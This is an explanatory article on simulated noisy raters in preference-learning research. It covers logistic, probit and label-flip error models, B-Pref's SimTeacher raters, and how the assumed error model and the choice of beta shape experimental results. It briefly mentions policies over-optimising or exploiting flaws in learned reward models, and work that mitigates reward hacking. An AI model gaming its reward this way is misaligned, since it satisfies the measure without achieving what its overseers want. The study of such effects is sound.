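# Simulated noisy raters in preference-learning research and how the assumed error model shapes the results

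## Why preference-learning research uses simulated raters

Preference learning trains AI systems on comparative judgements. A person compares two examples of a system's behaviour, or two answers to the same question, and records which is better. A learning algorithm uses many such judgements to estimate what the person wants and trains the system to produce it. The approach suits goals that people can recognise but cannot easily write as a formula. It is the basis of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers used to teach language models such as InstructGPT to follow instructions.

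In much preference-learning research, a program called a simulated rater makes the judgements instead of a person. It knows how much each option is worth and picks the better one, often with random mistakes that the researchers add. The researchers choose what kind of mistakes it makes, and that choice affects the results.

### From comparisons to a trained system

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents on simulated robots and Atari games, using the basic loop of preference learning. A *policy*, the neural network that chooses the agent's actions, acts in the simulator. The algorithm selects pairs of one- to two-second clips of this behaviour, and a rater labels each pair by marking one clip as better, calling the two equal, or declaring them impossible to compare. A second network, the *reward model*, assigns a number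 to each moment of behaviour, and training adjusts it so that the clips raters preferred tend to have higher totals. Meanwhile, the policy learns by trial and error (reinforcement learning) to collect as much of this reward as it can. As the policy improves, it behaves in new ways, which provides new pairs to label.

The rater compares options instead of scoring them because, as Christiano and colleagues found, people give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent absolute scores. But comparisons carry less information. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) note in their statistical survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that comparisons can identify only differences in reward, so adding the same constant to every option's score doesn't change the labels the model predicts.

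Experiments with simulated raters use two settings, control tasks and language models. In control tasks, an agent moves a simulated robot or plays a game, and the rater compares short clips of its behaviour. With language models, the rater compares two answers to the same prompt. Language model developers usually start from a model that has already learned to imitate human-written answers, fit a reward model to the comparisons, and then run reinforcement learning with a penalty that keeps the policy close to its starting point.

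*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, a method that trains a language model directly on preference labels, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. DPO still depends on a rule that links rewards to labels, because its derivation treats the language model itself as an implicit reward model.

### Why researchers replace people

Human raters are expensive at the scale these experiments need. Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, paid crowdworkers $3,000 to label one set of answers to 10,000 instructions, and a further $242 each time people evaluated a model. Their simulated raters, language models instructed to compare answers, cost 25 to 50 times less. Other experiments need far more labels. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, generated 100,000 comparisons, and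 Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, generated up to 300,000. At AlpacaFarm's human rate of about 30 cents a comparison, 300,000 comparisons would cost about $90,000.

In control tasks, labels also do not carry over well from one run to the next. The clips come from the policy being trained, so a new random seed or a changed algorithm produces new clips that need labels. Christiano and colleagues averaged five runs for each simulated-rater curve on the robotics tasks but could show only one run with human raters, and progress on one task (Hopper) was irregular because a contractor had departed from the usual labelling schedule. In *B-Pref*, a benchmark for preference learning in control tasks, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) call real human input prohibitive because researchers cannot evaluate candidate algorithms quickly with it. They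 ran each configuration ten times. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) uses synthetic labels for the sake of scalability and reproducibility. Some experiments would hardly be possible with human raters. In *Crowd-PrefRL*, a study of learning from several raters at once, Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern (2024) compared ways of combining labels on 300 different crowds, with 3,300 raters in total.

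Simulated raters are cheaper and faster than human ones, but the more important reason to use them is that they have a known *true reward*, the score that the experimenter treats as correct and hides from the learning algorithm. The reward behind a person's choices can't be looked up. If a system trained on human labels turns out badly, the labels may have been wrong, the reward model may have learned the wrong reward from them, or the policy may have exploited flaws in the reward model, and it is hard to tell which. With a known true reward, the experimenter can check every label and score the finished system. Lee and colleagues score an agent trained on preferences by dividing the true reward it earns by that of an agent trained directly on the true reward. A ratio of 1 means that nothing was lost by learning from comparisons.

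Some effects are hard to measure without simulated raters. Researchers had often noticed over-optimisation, in which a system trained too hard against a learned reward gets worse by human standards, but human labels were too expensive for them to measure it carefully. Gao and colleagues replaced the human raters with a large "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, trained smaller reward models on its labels, and then optimised answers against the smaller models. The gold score first rose and then fell, and they could fit curves to both changes.

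In a control task, the true reward is defined by a formula, for instance one based on a robot's position and speed, but no such formula exists for the quality of a language model's answer to a question. Gao and colleagues' gold model was a network that others had trained to predict human preferences, so its score is the true reward only because the experimenters chose to treat it that way.

### The oracle, the reward gap and the error rate

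The simplest simulated rater is the *oracle*, which always picks the option with the higher true reward. Christiano and colleagues used one that declared a tie when two clips earned the same reward. Oracles remain common. For example, *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) uses only oracle labels in its main experiments.

An oracle makes no errors with respect to the true reward, but human raters can sometimes provide more useful labels. On simulated robots, Christiano and colleagues found that human labels ranged from half as efficient as oracle labels to equally efficient. On most Atari games, human labels did about as well as the same number of oracle labels or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer oracle labels. On a four-legged robot called Ant, though, human labels did clearly better. The raters had been told to prefer clips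 in which the robot stood upright, and this guidance was more useful than the task's own reward.

Two quantities describe how a simulated rater differs from the oracle. The *reward gap* is the difference in true reward between the two options in a pair. If one clip earns 12 and the other 9, the gap is 3. The *error rate* is the share of pairs on which the rater's label contradicts the true reward. A rater who gets 150 of 1,000 pairs wrong has an error rate of 15%. The oracle has an error rate of zero, and random guessing gives about 50%.

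A simulated rater's error rate can depend on which pairs it labels. The rater in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) mislabels a pair more often when the two answers have similar scores, so its error rate rises if the experimenter gives it closer pairs. A rater that reverses 15% of its labels at random has the same error rate on any set of pairs. Both raters may have a 15% error rate on some set of pairs, but most of the first rater's mistakes are between answers of nearly equal quality, while the random rater occasionally prefers a terrible answer to an excellent one.

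Readers cannot determine a simulated rater's error rate from the noise setting alone. *ABC-Align* (2026) adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to each reward gap and describes roughly 30% of pairs as ambiguous, meaning that the noisy label can differ from the noiseless one. However, under the distributions it specifies, the reward gaps have a standard deviation of about 6.3, so the noise reverses only about 2 to 3% of labels.

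### Three places where a model of error enters

Assumptions about rater error enter an experiment at three separate points.

The *generating model* is the rule the simulated rater uses to turn true rewards into labels. It determines how often labels are wrong and on which pairs. An oracle is a generating model that makes no errors.

The learner has its own *assumed model* of the rater. To fit a reward model, the algorithm must convert the difference between two options' scores into the probability that a rater prefers the higher-scoring one. Nearly all methods, including DPO, use the logistic choice model, in which the better option wins more often as the gap grows. Christiano and colleagues' learner also assumes that each answer has a 10% chance of being purely random, on the reasoning that people slip at some constant rate even when one clip is far better. They also ran the same algorithm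 on oracle labels, which contain no slips.

When several raters label the same pair, the method for merging their labels adds another assumption. A majority vote gives all raters equal weight, which makes sense if they are about equally reliable. The spectral meta-learner, which Chhan and colleagues recommend, estimates each rater's reliability from the pattern of labels, and its derivation assumes that raters make errors independently of one another.

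| Experiment | Generating model | Learner's assumed model | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, oracle runs | Oracle | Logistic choice, plus 10% random answers | None |
| Gao and colleagues | Gold reward model, no errors | Logistic choice | None |
| Lee and colleagues | Oracle and five variants, each altered in one respect | Logistic choice | None |
| Chhan and colleagues | Logistic choice with different settings for each rater, plus accidental flips | Logistic choice | Majority vote, or spectral meta-learner (independent errors) |

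The experimenter chooses the simulated rater's error model separately from the one the learner assumes, so the two may not match. According to Christiano and colleagues, a 2012 study by Wilson and others generated its synthetic feedback from the same statistical model that its learning method relied on. An experiment of that kind can show that a method works when its assumption holds. Lee and colleagues instead gave their learner no information about the type or degree of error in the labels, and they warn that this could lead to poor inference about preferences. Such a mismatch is closer to what a method faces with human raters, but whether it is realistic depends on how people actually err, which simulation alone cannot show.

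### Error and disagreement

The discussion so far has assumed that all raters share a single reward. Here, an *error* is a label that contradicts that reward, through a slip, inattention or a close call. *Disagreement* arises when raters have different rewards. For example, one rater might want short answers and another thorough ones, and both label accurately by their own standards.

Labels alone often don't show whether raters disagree because they make errors or because their rewards differ. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) quotes an agreement rate of 73% between human annotators who judged answers to general instructions. Two raters who share a reward and independently err on 16% of pairs would agree about 73% of the time (both right on 0.84 × 0.84 of the pairs, both wrong on 0.16 × 0.16). Two raters who never err would also agree 73% of the time if their rewards ordered 27% of the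 pairs in opposite ways. Researchers can report agreement for people because measuring it requires no true reward, but for the same reason it is no substitute for an error rate.

Papers differ in how carefully they separate noise from disagreement between annotators. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) uses "noise" only for unwanted variation that hides the true label, and treats disagreement that comes from people's beliefs and experiences as signal worth keeping. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) lists annotator disagreement among the causes of "annotation errors" and tests its method on corrupted labels. Evidence from real annotators favours caution about treating disagreement as noise. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) sorted the sources of disagreement in human-labelled datasets into ten categories and found that most cases came from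 factors such as underspecified tasks or the style of the answers. The simple noise usually assumed in reward modelling does not describe these cases well.

Researchers who simulate raters must specify whether there is one true reward or several. *ABC-Align* combines noise and disagreement by using two sources of labels. One follows the true reward with noise added, and the other, a "teacher", follows a different reward without noise. As the experimenter moves the teacher's reward further from the true one, more of the teacher's labels contradict the true reward. Chhan and colleagues assume a crowd in which a majority of raters choose noisily by a shared reward, while a minority may follow some other reward.

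Whether simulated raters share a reward matters because adding raters reduces the effect of independent errors but does not resolve disagreement. If eleven raters share a reward and each independently errs on 30% of pairs, their majority vote is wrong on only about 8%. But if eight of them follow one reward and three follow another, the vote goes to the eight whenever the two rewards conflict, and adding raters in the same proportions does not change this. Measured against the majority's reward, the three have a high error rate, so a method designed to discount unreliable raters may discount them too. Differing rewards also make it unclear what to score the trained system against. Liu and colleagues list an average over all raters, a subgroup's reward, a personalised reward and a robust compromise as possible targets, and regard choosing among them as the central statistical challenge that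 differing raters pose.

With human labels, a researcher may be unable to tell why a method has difficulty. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* reports difficulties after moving from an oracle to crowd-sourced human labels, but can only conjecture that the crowd's labels may mix several distinct preferences, which methods for a single rater struggle to capture.

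## How one simulated rater turns rewards into a choice

When every rater in an experiment shares one true reward, wrong labels come from the model that generates the labels. Most of these models include noise that has more effect when the two options are closer in reward, a fixed chance of flipping any label, or both. Some also let the rater call a tie, decline to compare two useless clips, or judge mainly by how a clip ends.

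### Errors that depend on the reward gap

The most common rule is the logistic choice model. It gives the probability p that the rater picks the better option:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−beta × gap))

Beta, the rationality parameter, controls how quickly the rater becomes reliable as the reward gap between the two options grows. To produce a label, the program computes p, the probability that the rater picks the better option. It then draws a random number between 0 and 1 and picks the better option if the number is below p. If the two options have equal rewards or beta is 0, p is 0.5 and the choice is a coin toss. As beta goes to infinity, the rater becomes an oracle that always picks the better option.

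With beta = 1, the rater picks the better option 52.5% of the time when the reward gap between the two options is 0.1, 73.1% of the time when it is 1, and 99.3% of the time when it is 5. The odds of a correct choice, p / (1 − p), equal exp(beta × gap), so each additional point in the gap multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

Papers often write the rule as a ratio. If the options have true rewards A and B, the rater picks the first with probability exp(beta × A) / (exp(beta × A) + exp(beta × B)). Dividing top and bottom by exp(beta × A) gives the formula above (with A − B as the gap), so only the difference between A and B matters. The ratio goes back to 1952, when the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry gave each item in a set of paired comparisons a positive strength. They set an item's chance of winning to its strength divided by the sum of the two strengths, so an item of strength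 3 beats an item of strength 1 three times in four. A simulated rater uses exp(beta × reward) as the strength. In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce derived the same ratio, for choices among any number of options, from the assumption that the odds between two options do not depend on what else is on offer. The name "Boltzmann" comes from statistical physics, where an exponential of the same form gives the probability that a system is in a state with a given energy.

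An older rule, the probit model, comes from the psychologist L. L. Thurstone. He proposed in 1927 that a person's impression of an item varies from one occasion to the next along a bell curve, and that the person picks whichever item makes the stronger impression at that moment. A simulated rater of this kind adds Gaussian noise to the true reward of each option and compares the noisy values. It picks the better option with probability

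p = Φ(gap / s)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and s is the standard deviation of the noise in the difference. If both options receive independent noise of the same size, s is 1.41 times the standard deviation of the noise on each. The logistic model results from the same procedure if the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer upper tail. *ABC-Align*, which adds noise directly to the reward gap, uses a probit rater if that noise is Gaussian.

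The logistic and probit raters are hard to tell apart on close pairs. A probit rater with s = 1.62 matches the logistic rater with beta = 1 to within a tenth of a percentage point at reward gaps of 0.1 and 1. At a gap of 5, the logistic rater still errs about 7 times in 1,000 and the probit rater about once, and the probit rater's error rate falls much faster as the gap grows further. In most simulations, this difference matters less than whether the rater also makes mistakes unrelated to the gap.

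### Errors that ignore the gap

A person can press the wrong key even when one clip is obviously better. Simulations represent this with a flip probability, epsilon, which is the chance that the program reverses the rater's choice. Epsilon is the same for every pair, so if the rater makes no other errors, the final label favors the better option with probability 1 − epsilon.

To combine the two error models, the program first samples a choice from the logistic model and then flips it with probability epsilon. The final label is correct in two cases: the rater chose correctly and no flip occurred, or it chose wrongly and a flip repaired the error. Adding the two gives

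p × (1 − epsilon) + (1 − p) × epsilon = epsilon + (1 − 2 × epsilon) × p

When p is 0.5, the result is also 0.5, because flipping a 50/50 choice leaves it 50/50. As p approaches 1, the result approaches 1 − epsilon, so no reward gap is large enough to make the rater fully reliable. The table shows how often each rater picks the better option.

| Reward gap | Logistic, beta = 1 | Flips only, epsilon = 0.1 | Both |
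|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 90% | 52.0% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 90% | 68.5% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 90% | 89.5% |

Flips barely change the result on the closest pairs, where logistic noise already makes the choice close to a guess, but they cause nearly all the errors when the two rewards differ by 5.

Suppose a data set contains equal numbers of pairs with reward gaps of 0.1, 1 and 5. The logistic rater gets 25% of them wrong, against 10% for the rater that only flips, but it loses less reward. Each wrong choice loses an amount of reward equal to the gap, so the logistic rater loses an average of 0.12 per pair and the flipping rater 0.20. The flipping rater loses more because it gets 10% of the five-point pairs wrong, which loses an average of half a point on each of those pairs.

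The logistic rater's average loss also has a maximum. With beta = 1, it peaks at 0.28, when the gap is about 1.3. The loss is smaller on closer pairs because there is little to lose, and on wider ones because the rater seldom errs. The flipping rater loses a tenth of the gap on average, however large the gap is. These figures count only the reward given up in the choice itself, and errors that give up little reward may also harm a learner. Lee and colleagues found that agents often did poorly with either kind of rater.

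Some papers describe careless errors as random answers instead of flips, and the two error rates are not equivalent. A random answer is right half the time, so a rater that answers at random on 10% of pairs reverses only 5% of its labels. The 10% of random answers that Christiano and colleagues built into their learner corresponds to a flip rate of epsilon = 0.05, half the rate B-Pref uses for its careless rater.

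### The SimTeacher algorithm

B-Pref generates all its labels with one program, SimTeacher. It takes two clips of equal length and five settings: beta, epsilon, a discount factor gamma, a skip threshold and an equal threshold. It then runs four steps.

1. It adds up the true reward in each clip. If both totals are below the skip threshold, it gives no label, and the learner discards the pair.
2. If the totals differ by less than the equal threshold, it calls the pair a tie.
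3. Otherwise it samples a choice from the logistic model with the given beta, using totals that gamma may have reweighted.
4. It reverses that choice with probability epsilon.

The order of the steps matters when a rater has more than one fault. Step 2 removes the closest pairs before the logistic model can mislabel them, so a rater that calls ties makes fewer logistic errors than one with the same beta that must always choose. Step 4 flips only definite choices, never ties or skipped pairs.

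Lee and colleagues define six raters by changing these settings.

| Rater | beta | gamma | epsilon | Skip threshold | Equal threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | infinite | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stoc | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistake | infinite | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Skip | infinite | 1 | 0 | above 0 | 0 |
| Equal | infinite | 1 | 0 | 0 | above 0 |
| Myopic | infinite | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The paper's appendix lists epsilon = 0 for the Mistake rater, but the main text gives 0.1. The appendix value must be an error, since it would make the rater an oracle.

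Only the Stoc, Mistake and Myopic raters contradict the true reward. The Skip and Equal raters choose neither option in some pairs and choose correctly in all the others. On a difficult walking task, both raters were more useful to the learner than the oracle.

The Skip rater represents a person who sees no point in choosing between two clips that both lack the desired behaviour, such as two in which a robot lies on the floor. The Equal rater represents a person who cannot see a meaningful difference between two clips. Its ties still carry information, because the program stores each tie as an evenly split label, (0.5, 0.5), which the learner fits best by giving both clips the same total reward.

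A fixed threshold would suit some tasks and not others, because their rewards have different scales. Lee and colleagues therefore tie both thresholds to the agent's performance. They take the current policy's average reward per episode, scale it down to the length of a clip, and set the threshold at 10% of the result. If a walking robot earns 40 points in a 1,000-step episode early in training, an average 50-step clip is worth 2 points and the threshold is 0.2. When the robot later earns 400 points, the threshold rises to 2, so a one-point difference between clips that once counted as a preference now counts as a tie.

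A skip threshold of zero disables skipping only if clip totals cannot be negative. This is true of the tasks in B-Pref but not of all tasks. In *Residual Reward Models*, Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025) train a robot arm to reach for an object, and the true reward is minus the distance between hand and object. Every clip in which the hand has not yet reached the object has a negative total, so SimTeacher, run as written with a threshold of zero, would discard almost every pair.

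### Short-sighted raters

The Myopic rater represents someone who remembers the end of a clip better than its beginning. It multiplies the reward at each step by gamma raised to the number of steps remaining, so with gamma = 0.9 the last step counts in full, the one before it counts 0.9, and the step ten places before the end counts 0.35. In a 50-step clip, the last ten steps carry about 65% of the total weight. (Reinforcement learning algorithms also use a discount factor, usually written gamma as well, but theirs reduces the weight of later rewards.)

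Suppose one clip earns a point at each of its first 40 steps and nothing afterwards, and another earns a point only at each of its last ten steps. The true totals are 40 and 10, but after reweighting they are about 3.4 and 6.5, so the Myopic rater prefers the second clip.

The Myopic rater's errors differ from logistic noise and flips because they are not random. If the Mistake rater labels the same pair many times, about nine in ten labels are correct, so the majority label is almost certainly right. When the Myopic rater mislabels a pair, it gives the same wrong answer every time. Its errors are a form of feature-dependent noise because they depend on when the reward arrives within the clip, and they can occur even on pairs with large reward gaps.

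Steps 1 and 2 of SimTeacher use unweighted reward totals even when gamma is below 1. A short-sighted rater that also calls ties would therefore use the total reward of each clip to decide whether two clips are equal, but give more weight to their endings when choosing between them. None of the six standard raters is both short-sighted and able to call ties, so this inconsistency only affects experimenters who build mixed raters from the same code.

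### One beta, different error rates

In the logistic model, beta appears only as a multiplier of the reward gap, so multiplying every reward by ten and dividing beta by ten leaves all the probabilities unchanged. If the experimenter multiplies the rewards by ten and leaves beta alone, the rater's error rate on the mixture of gaps of 0.1, 1 and 5 above falls from 25% to 9%. Dividing the rewards by ten instead raises it from 25% to 45%, which is close to guessing. The task and its best policies are the same in all three cases.

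Some papers report a temperature, which is 1 divided by beta. Doubling the temperature halves the exponent in the logistic formula, which takes the square root of the odds. If the rater labels a pair correctly 90% of the time, the odds of a correct label are 9 to 1. Doubling the temperature lowers them to 3 to 1, so the rater is right 75% of the time. Halving every reward at a fixed temperature has the same effect.

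B-Pref uses beta = 1 on tasks from two collections with different reward scales. According to the formulas that Cao and colleagues list, a robot arm in the Meta-World collection can earn up to 10 points per step, while a walking robot in the DeepMind Control Suite can earn at most 1. B-Pref's clips last 25 steps in Meta-World and 50 in the Control Suite, so the highest possible totals are 250 and 50. If one clip is better than another by 1% of the maximum, the gap is 2.5 points in Meta-World and 0.5 in the Control Suite. The Stoc rater then picks the better clip 92% of the time on the Meta-World task and 62% of the time on the Control Suite task. Lee and colleagues adjusted the skip and equal thresholds to the scale of each task but kept beta fixed, so differences in how learners cope with the Stoc rater across tasks partly reflect different amounts of noise.

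The amount of noise also changes during training. When a walking robot has barely learned to stand, two of its clips might earn 1 and 1.5 points, and the Stoc rater is right 62% of the time. Once the robot can walk, two clips might earn 30 and 40 points, and the rater errs about once in 22,000 comparisons. The Mistake rater reverses a tenth of the labels in both cases. The noise depends on how pairs are chosen, too. Lee and colleagues report that the Equal rater called more ties when the learner selected the pairs it was most uncertain about than when it used other selection methods. Those pairs had smaller gaps relative to the threshold, and a logistic rater makes most of its errors on small gaps.

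Because the Boltzmann model sums reward over time, lengthening the trajectories also affects the rater's accuracy in the same way as scaling up the reward. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, use preferences to correct flawed hand-written rewards. They sample labels from the Boltzmann model but have the rater compare whole trajectories instead of short clips, to reduce the problems caused by a wrong model of human preferences. Their tasks range from 100 steps in a small grid world to 5,760 steps in a simulation of insulin treatment for diabetes. An advantage of 0.01 points per step adds up to a gap of 1 over 100 steps, which a rater with beta = 1 detects 73% of the time. Over 5,760 steps it adds up to 57.6 if later steps count in full, and the rater practically never errs. Averaging over the steps instead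 of summing would remove this effect, but the gap would then be 0.01 on both tasks and the labels would be almost random.

An experimenter can avoid these accidents by choosing beta separately for each task. One method is to adjust beta until the average probability of error on a sample of pairs reaches a chosen level, such as 15%. Another is to divide the reward gaps by their typical size before applying the logistic formula, so that beta = 1 means roughly the same thing across tasks. Both methods depend on the sampled pairs, so if the policy improves during training, the experimenter has to repeat the adjustment or accept that the noise level will change.

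### B-Pref's settings in later experiments

Researchers have continued to use B-Pref's settings, often with changes that alter the amount of noise more than the numbers suggest.

The simplest change is to raise the flip probability, epsilon. Cao and colleagues' method adds a correction learned from preferences to a reward available before training. They tested it on a button-pressing task with epsilon at 0.1 and 0.15. An existing learner without the prior reward succeeded in 16.0% of attempts at the lower rate and 2.3% at the higher one. The version of their method that did best at the lower rate fell from 98.8% to 46.0%. Five extra wrong labels per hundred cut its success rate by more than half, so a result at B-Pref's standard setting of 0.1 is weak evidence about raters who are only slightly more careless.

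Kim and Choi (2026), in *To Go Far, Go Together*, train robots for up to 100 simulated users with different preferences, such as how fast the robot should walk. They apply all five faults to every pair, rather than giving each rater one. Gamma is 0.9 and epsilon is 0.1, as in B-Pref, but beta is 12. Pairs become ties when their totals differ by less than 10% of the user's average clip total. A user's reward in this experiment is at most 1 per step, and discounting reduces the highest possible total for a 25-step clip from 25 to about 9.3. If two totals differ by 0.2, the rater would choose correctly only 55% of the time with beta = 1, compared with 92% with beta = 12.

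Their tie threshold adjusts to each user, but beta is the same for everyone. If a user's average clip is worth 2 points, gaps under 0.2 become ties, and the logistic step errs on at most 8% of the remaining pairs. If the average is 0.5, only gaps under 0.05 become ties, and the logistic step can err 35% of the time on the closest remaining pairs. Users whose preferred behaviour is rare in the data will tend to have low averages, so their simulated labels are noisier for reasons unrelated to how carefully they choose. Kim and Choi also train every reward model until it agrees with an oracle on at least 90% of held-out pairs. This limits the damage from noise, but it requires correct labels, which a developer working with people would not have.

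In *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) ask simulated users to label single clips as good or bad rather than compare two clips. Each clip has a score between 0 and 1, and a user without errors calls it good if the score is above 0.5. For each label, the program picks one of the five B-Pref faults at random and applies it. The logistic fault uses the distance between the score and 0.5 instead of the gap between two clips.

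| Setting | Lee and colleagues | Kim and Choi | Kim and colleagues, milder noise | Kim and colleagues, stronger noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| beta | 1 | 12 | 1 | 0.5 |
| gamma | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.85 |
| epsilon | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Skip | Both clips below 10% of the agent's average | Both clips below 10% of the user's average | 10% of labels, at random | 25% of labels, at random |
| Equal | Gap below 10% of the agent's average | Gap below 10% of the user's average | Score within 0.1 of the cut-off | Score within 0.2 of the cut-off |
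| Faults | One per rater | All five on every pair | One drawn for each label | One drawn for each label |

The milder condition in Kim and colleagues has the same beta as B-Pref's Stoc rater, but its choices are much noisier. Since a score can be at most 0.5 away from the cut-off, the logistic fault gives the correct label at most 62% of the time, even for a perfect clip. With beta = 0.5, the best case is 56%. Beta would have to be about 4.4 for the rater to label a perfect clip correctly 90% of the time. The logistic fault applies to one label in five, so it reverses at least 7.5% of all labels in the milder condition, while accidental flips reverse 2%.

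Kim and colleagues report that their two conditions alter 16% and 28% of the labels. These percentages are a better measure of how severe the noise is than the values of beta, although they combine faults with different effects. For example, their skip fault deletes labels at random, which only leaves the learner with fewer of them. In B-Pref, the skip fault removes pairs in which both clips are poor, which changes the kind of behaviour the learner receives labels for.

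Other experiments drop ties more readily than any other part of B-Pref. In Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, every label is a choice of one trajectory over the other. When Cao and colleagues replaced their simulated rater with five volunteers, they asked the volunteers to avoid ties so that every question would produce a decision. A rater who must choose between two nearly equal clips has to guess. The logistic model reproduces that guess as a label, which the learner cannot distinguish from a firm preference.

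## What the choice models assume about human rationality

The logistic and probit models describe how people choose, so an experiment that simulates raters with either model relies on assumptions about people, even though no people take part. Four of these assumptions matter most for preference learning.

The choice models assume that a person has a fixed reward in mind for each clip or answer, and that it stays the same from one day to the next, when the two options are swapped on the screen, and when the question is reworded. They allow the person's labels to vary from one showing to the next, but only by chance.

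The choice models assume that a rater picks the better option more than half the time, even if only slightly more on close pairs, so enough labels for one pair would eventually reveal the better option. Accidental label flips with probability epsilon preserve this property as long as epsilon is below 0.5. B-Pref's Myopic rater lacks this property because it can pick the worse clip every time.

The choice models assume that errors depend only on the reward gap. Two pairs of clips with a gap of 1 have the same error rate, even if the clips in one pair differ only in speed while the other pair shows a fast, wobbly walk and a slow, steady one. Most people would probably find the speed comparison easier.

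The choice models assume that errors are independent across pairs and across raters. Majority voting relies on the independence across raters, because if they all made mistakes on the same pairs, the majority would be wrong as often as any one of them.

### Luce's axiom and the odds rule

Under Luce's choice axiom, the probability of picking A from a set of options equals the probability that the choice falls within a subset containing A, multiplied by the probability of picking A when only that subset is on offer. The odds of A against B are therefore the same whether or not a third option C is available.

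Suppose a person chooses among A, B and C. Whatever the three probabilities are, the odds of A against C equal the odds of A against B times the odds of B against C, because B's probability cancels. The axiom makes each of these odds the same in a straight choice between two options, so the rule must also hold across three separate pairs:

odds(A over C) = odds(A over B) × odds(B over C)

If a rater picks A over B 75% of the time and B over C 75% of the time, the odds are 3 to 1 in both cases. Under the logistic model, the odds of A over C must then be 9 to 1, so the rater picks A 90% of the time. The odds multiply because the utility gap between A and C is the sum of the two smaller gaps, and the exponential turns that sum into a product.

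Researchers can test whether people follow the odds rule using only repeated labels on three pairs, without knowing the underlying rewards. The table applies the rule to simulated raters and three options with evenly spaced rewards.

| Simulated rater | A over B | B over C | A over C | What the odds rule requires for A over C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 75% | 75% | 90% | 90% |
| Probit | 75% | 75% | 91.1% | 90% |
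| Logistic, then flips with epsilon = 0.1 | 70% | 70% | 82% | 84.5% |
| Flips only, epsilon = 0.1 | 90% | 90% | 90% | 98.8% |

The probit rater comes so close to satisfying Luce's axiom that a researcher would need roughly 3,000 labels of A against C to distinguish it from a logistic rater, even knowing the exact percentages for the other two pairs. A rater that only flips labels at random clearly violates the axiom because its error rate doesn't depend on the gap between the options. B-Pref's Stoc rater therefore obeys the axiom and its Mistake rater violates it, so a benchmark that includes both tests learners under two incompatible accounts of human choice.

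Luce's choice axiom fails in a well-known way when there are more than two options. Suppose a commuter takes the car and a red bus equally often, and the city adds a blue bus that differs only in colour. The axiom keeps the odds of car against red bus at 1 to 1, so if the two buses are equally popular, each option gets a third of the trips. A real commuter would more likely keep driving half the time. Preference learning mostly avoids this problem because its raters see only two options at once.

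### Arguments for the logistic model

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, apply the logistic formula to much more than comparisons. They treat a demonstration, a push that corrects a robot's arm, or a press of its off switch as a choice from a set of options, and assume that the probability of each choice rises exponentially with its reward. They justify this by starting from a satisficing agent, whose choices on average come within some tolerance of the best reward. Many patterns of choice fit that description. The logistic formula gives the one with maximum entropy, meaning the least predictable, so it adds no assumption about the person beyond the size of the average shortfall. A larger tolerance gives a smaller beta.

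Under this argument, a rater's beta varies from pair to pair if the tolerance applies to each pair separately. The average shortfall on a pair is the chance of a wrong choice times the reward gap, so a rater with a tolerance of 0.25 can err 25% of the time when the gap is 1, but only 5% of the time when the gap is 5. In the logistic formula, these error rates correspond to beta = 1.1 and beta = 0.59. The argument gives one beta for all pairs only if the tolerance applies to the average shortfall over the whole set of pairs, so that the rater may lose more on some pairs than on others.

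Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue against the logistic model but also present justifications for it. One is based on the effort of thinking. A rater who doesn't look at the clips can only guess at random, and becoming more certain takes effort. Suppose each unit of information takes a fixed amount of effort, with information measured as the drop in entropy from a random guess. A rater who weighs the reward from a better choice against this effort will choose with exactly the logistic probabilities, and beta equals 1 divided by the effort per unit of information. On this account, beta depends on the rater's circumstances as well as the rater. It should fall as the person tires and rise if the interface makes the clips easier to judge, whereas most simulations keep it fixed.

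Random-utility models, such as Thurstone's, place the randomness in the rater's impressions. They yield the logistic model if the noise is Gumbel and independent across the two options. Independence is doubtful for two clips that look nearly alike, because a passing impression of one probably affects the other too, and the shared part of the noise cancels out. If each clip has Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1 and the clips' utilities differ by 1, a rater picks the better clip 76% of the time when the noise is independent and 94% of the time when its correlation is 0.8. Random-utility models can therefore let the error rate depend on how similar the options are, though the logistic special case does not.

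### Objections from choice experiments

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mainly object that people depart from the best choice systematically. Their examples include framing effects, anchoring on an initial number, loss aversion, and misjudgement of very high or low probabilities. Random noise around a stable reward produces none of these, and collecting more labels does not average them away.

*Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) summarises several experiments directly relevant to raters. People choose differently when they read of a 90% survival rate than when they read of a 10% mortality rate, although the two are the same fact. Some people choose A over B directly but then rate B higher on a scale, so no single reward per option can explain both answers. The order of presentation and the presence of irrelevant alternatives also influence choices.

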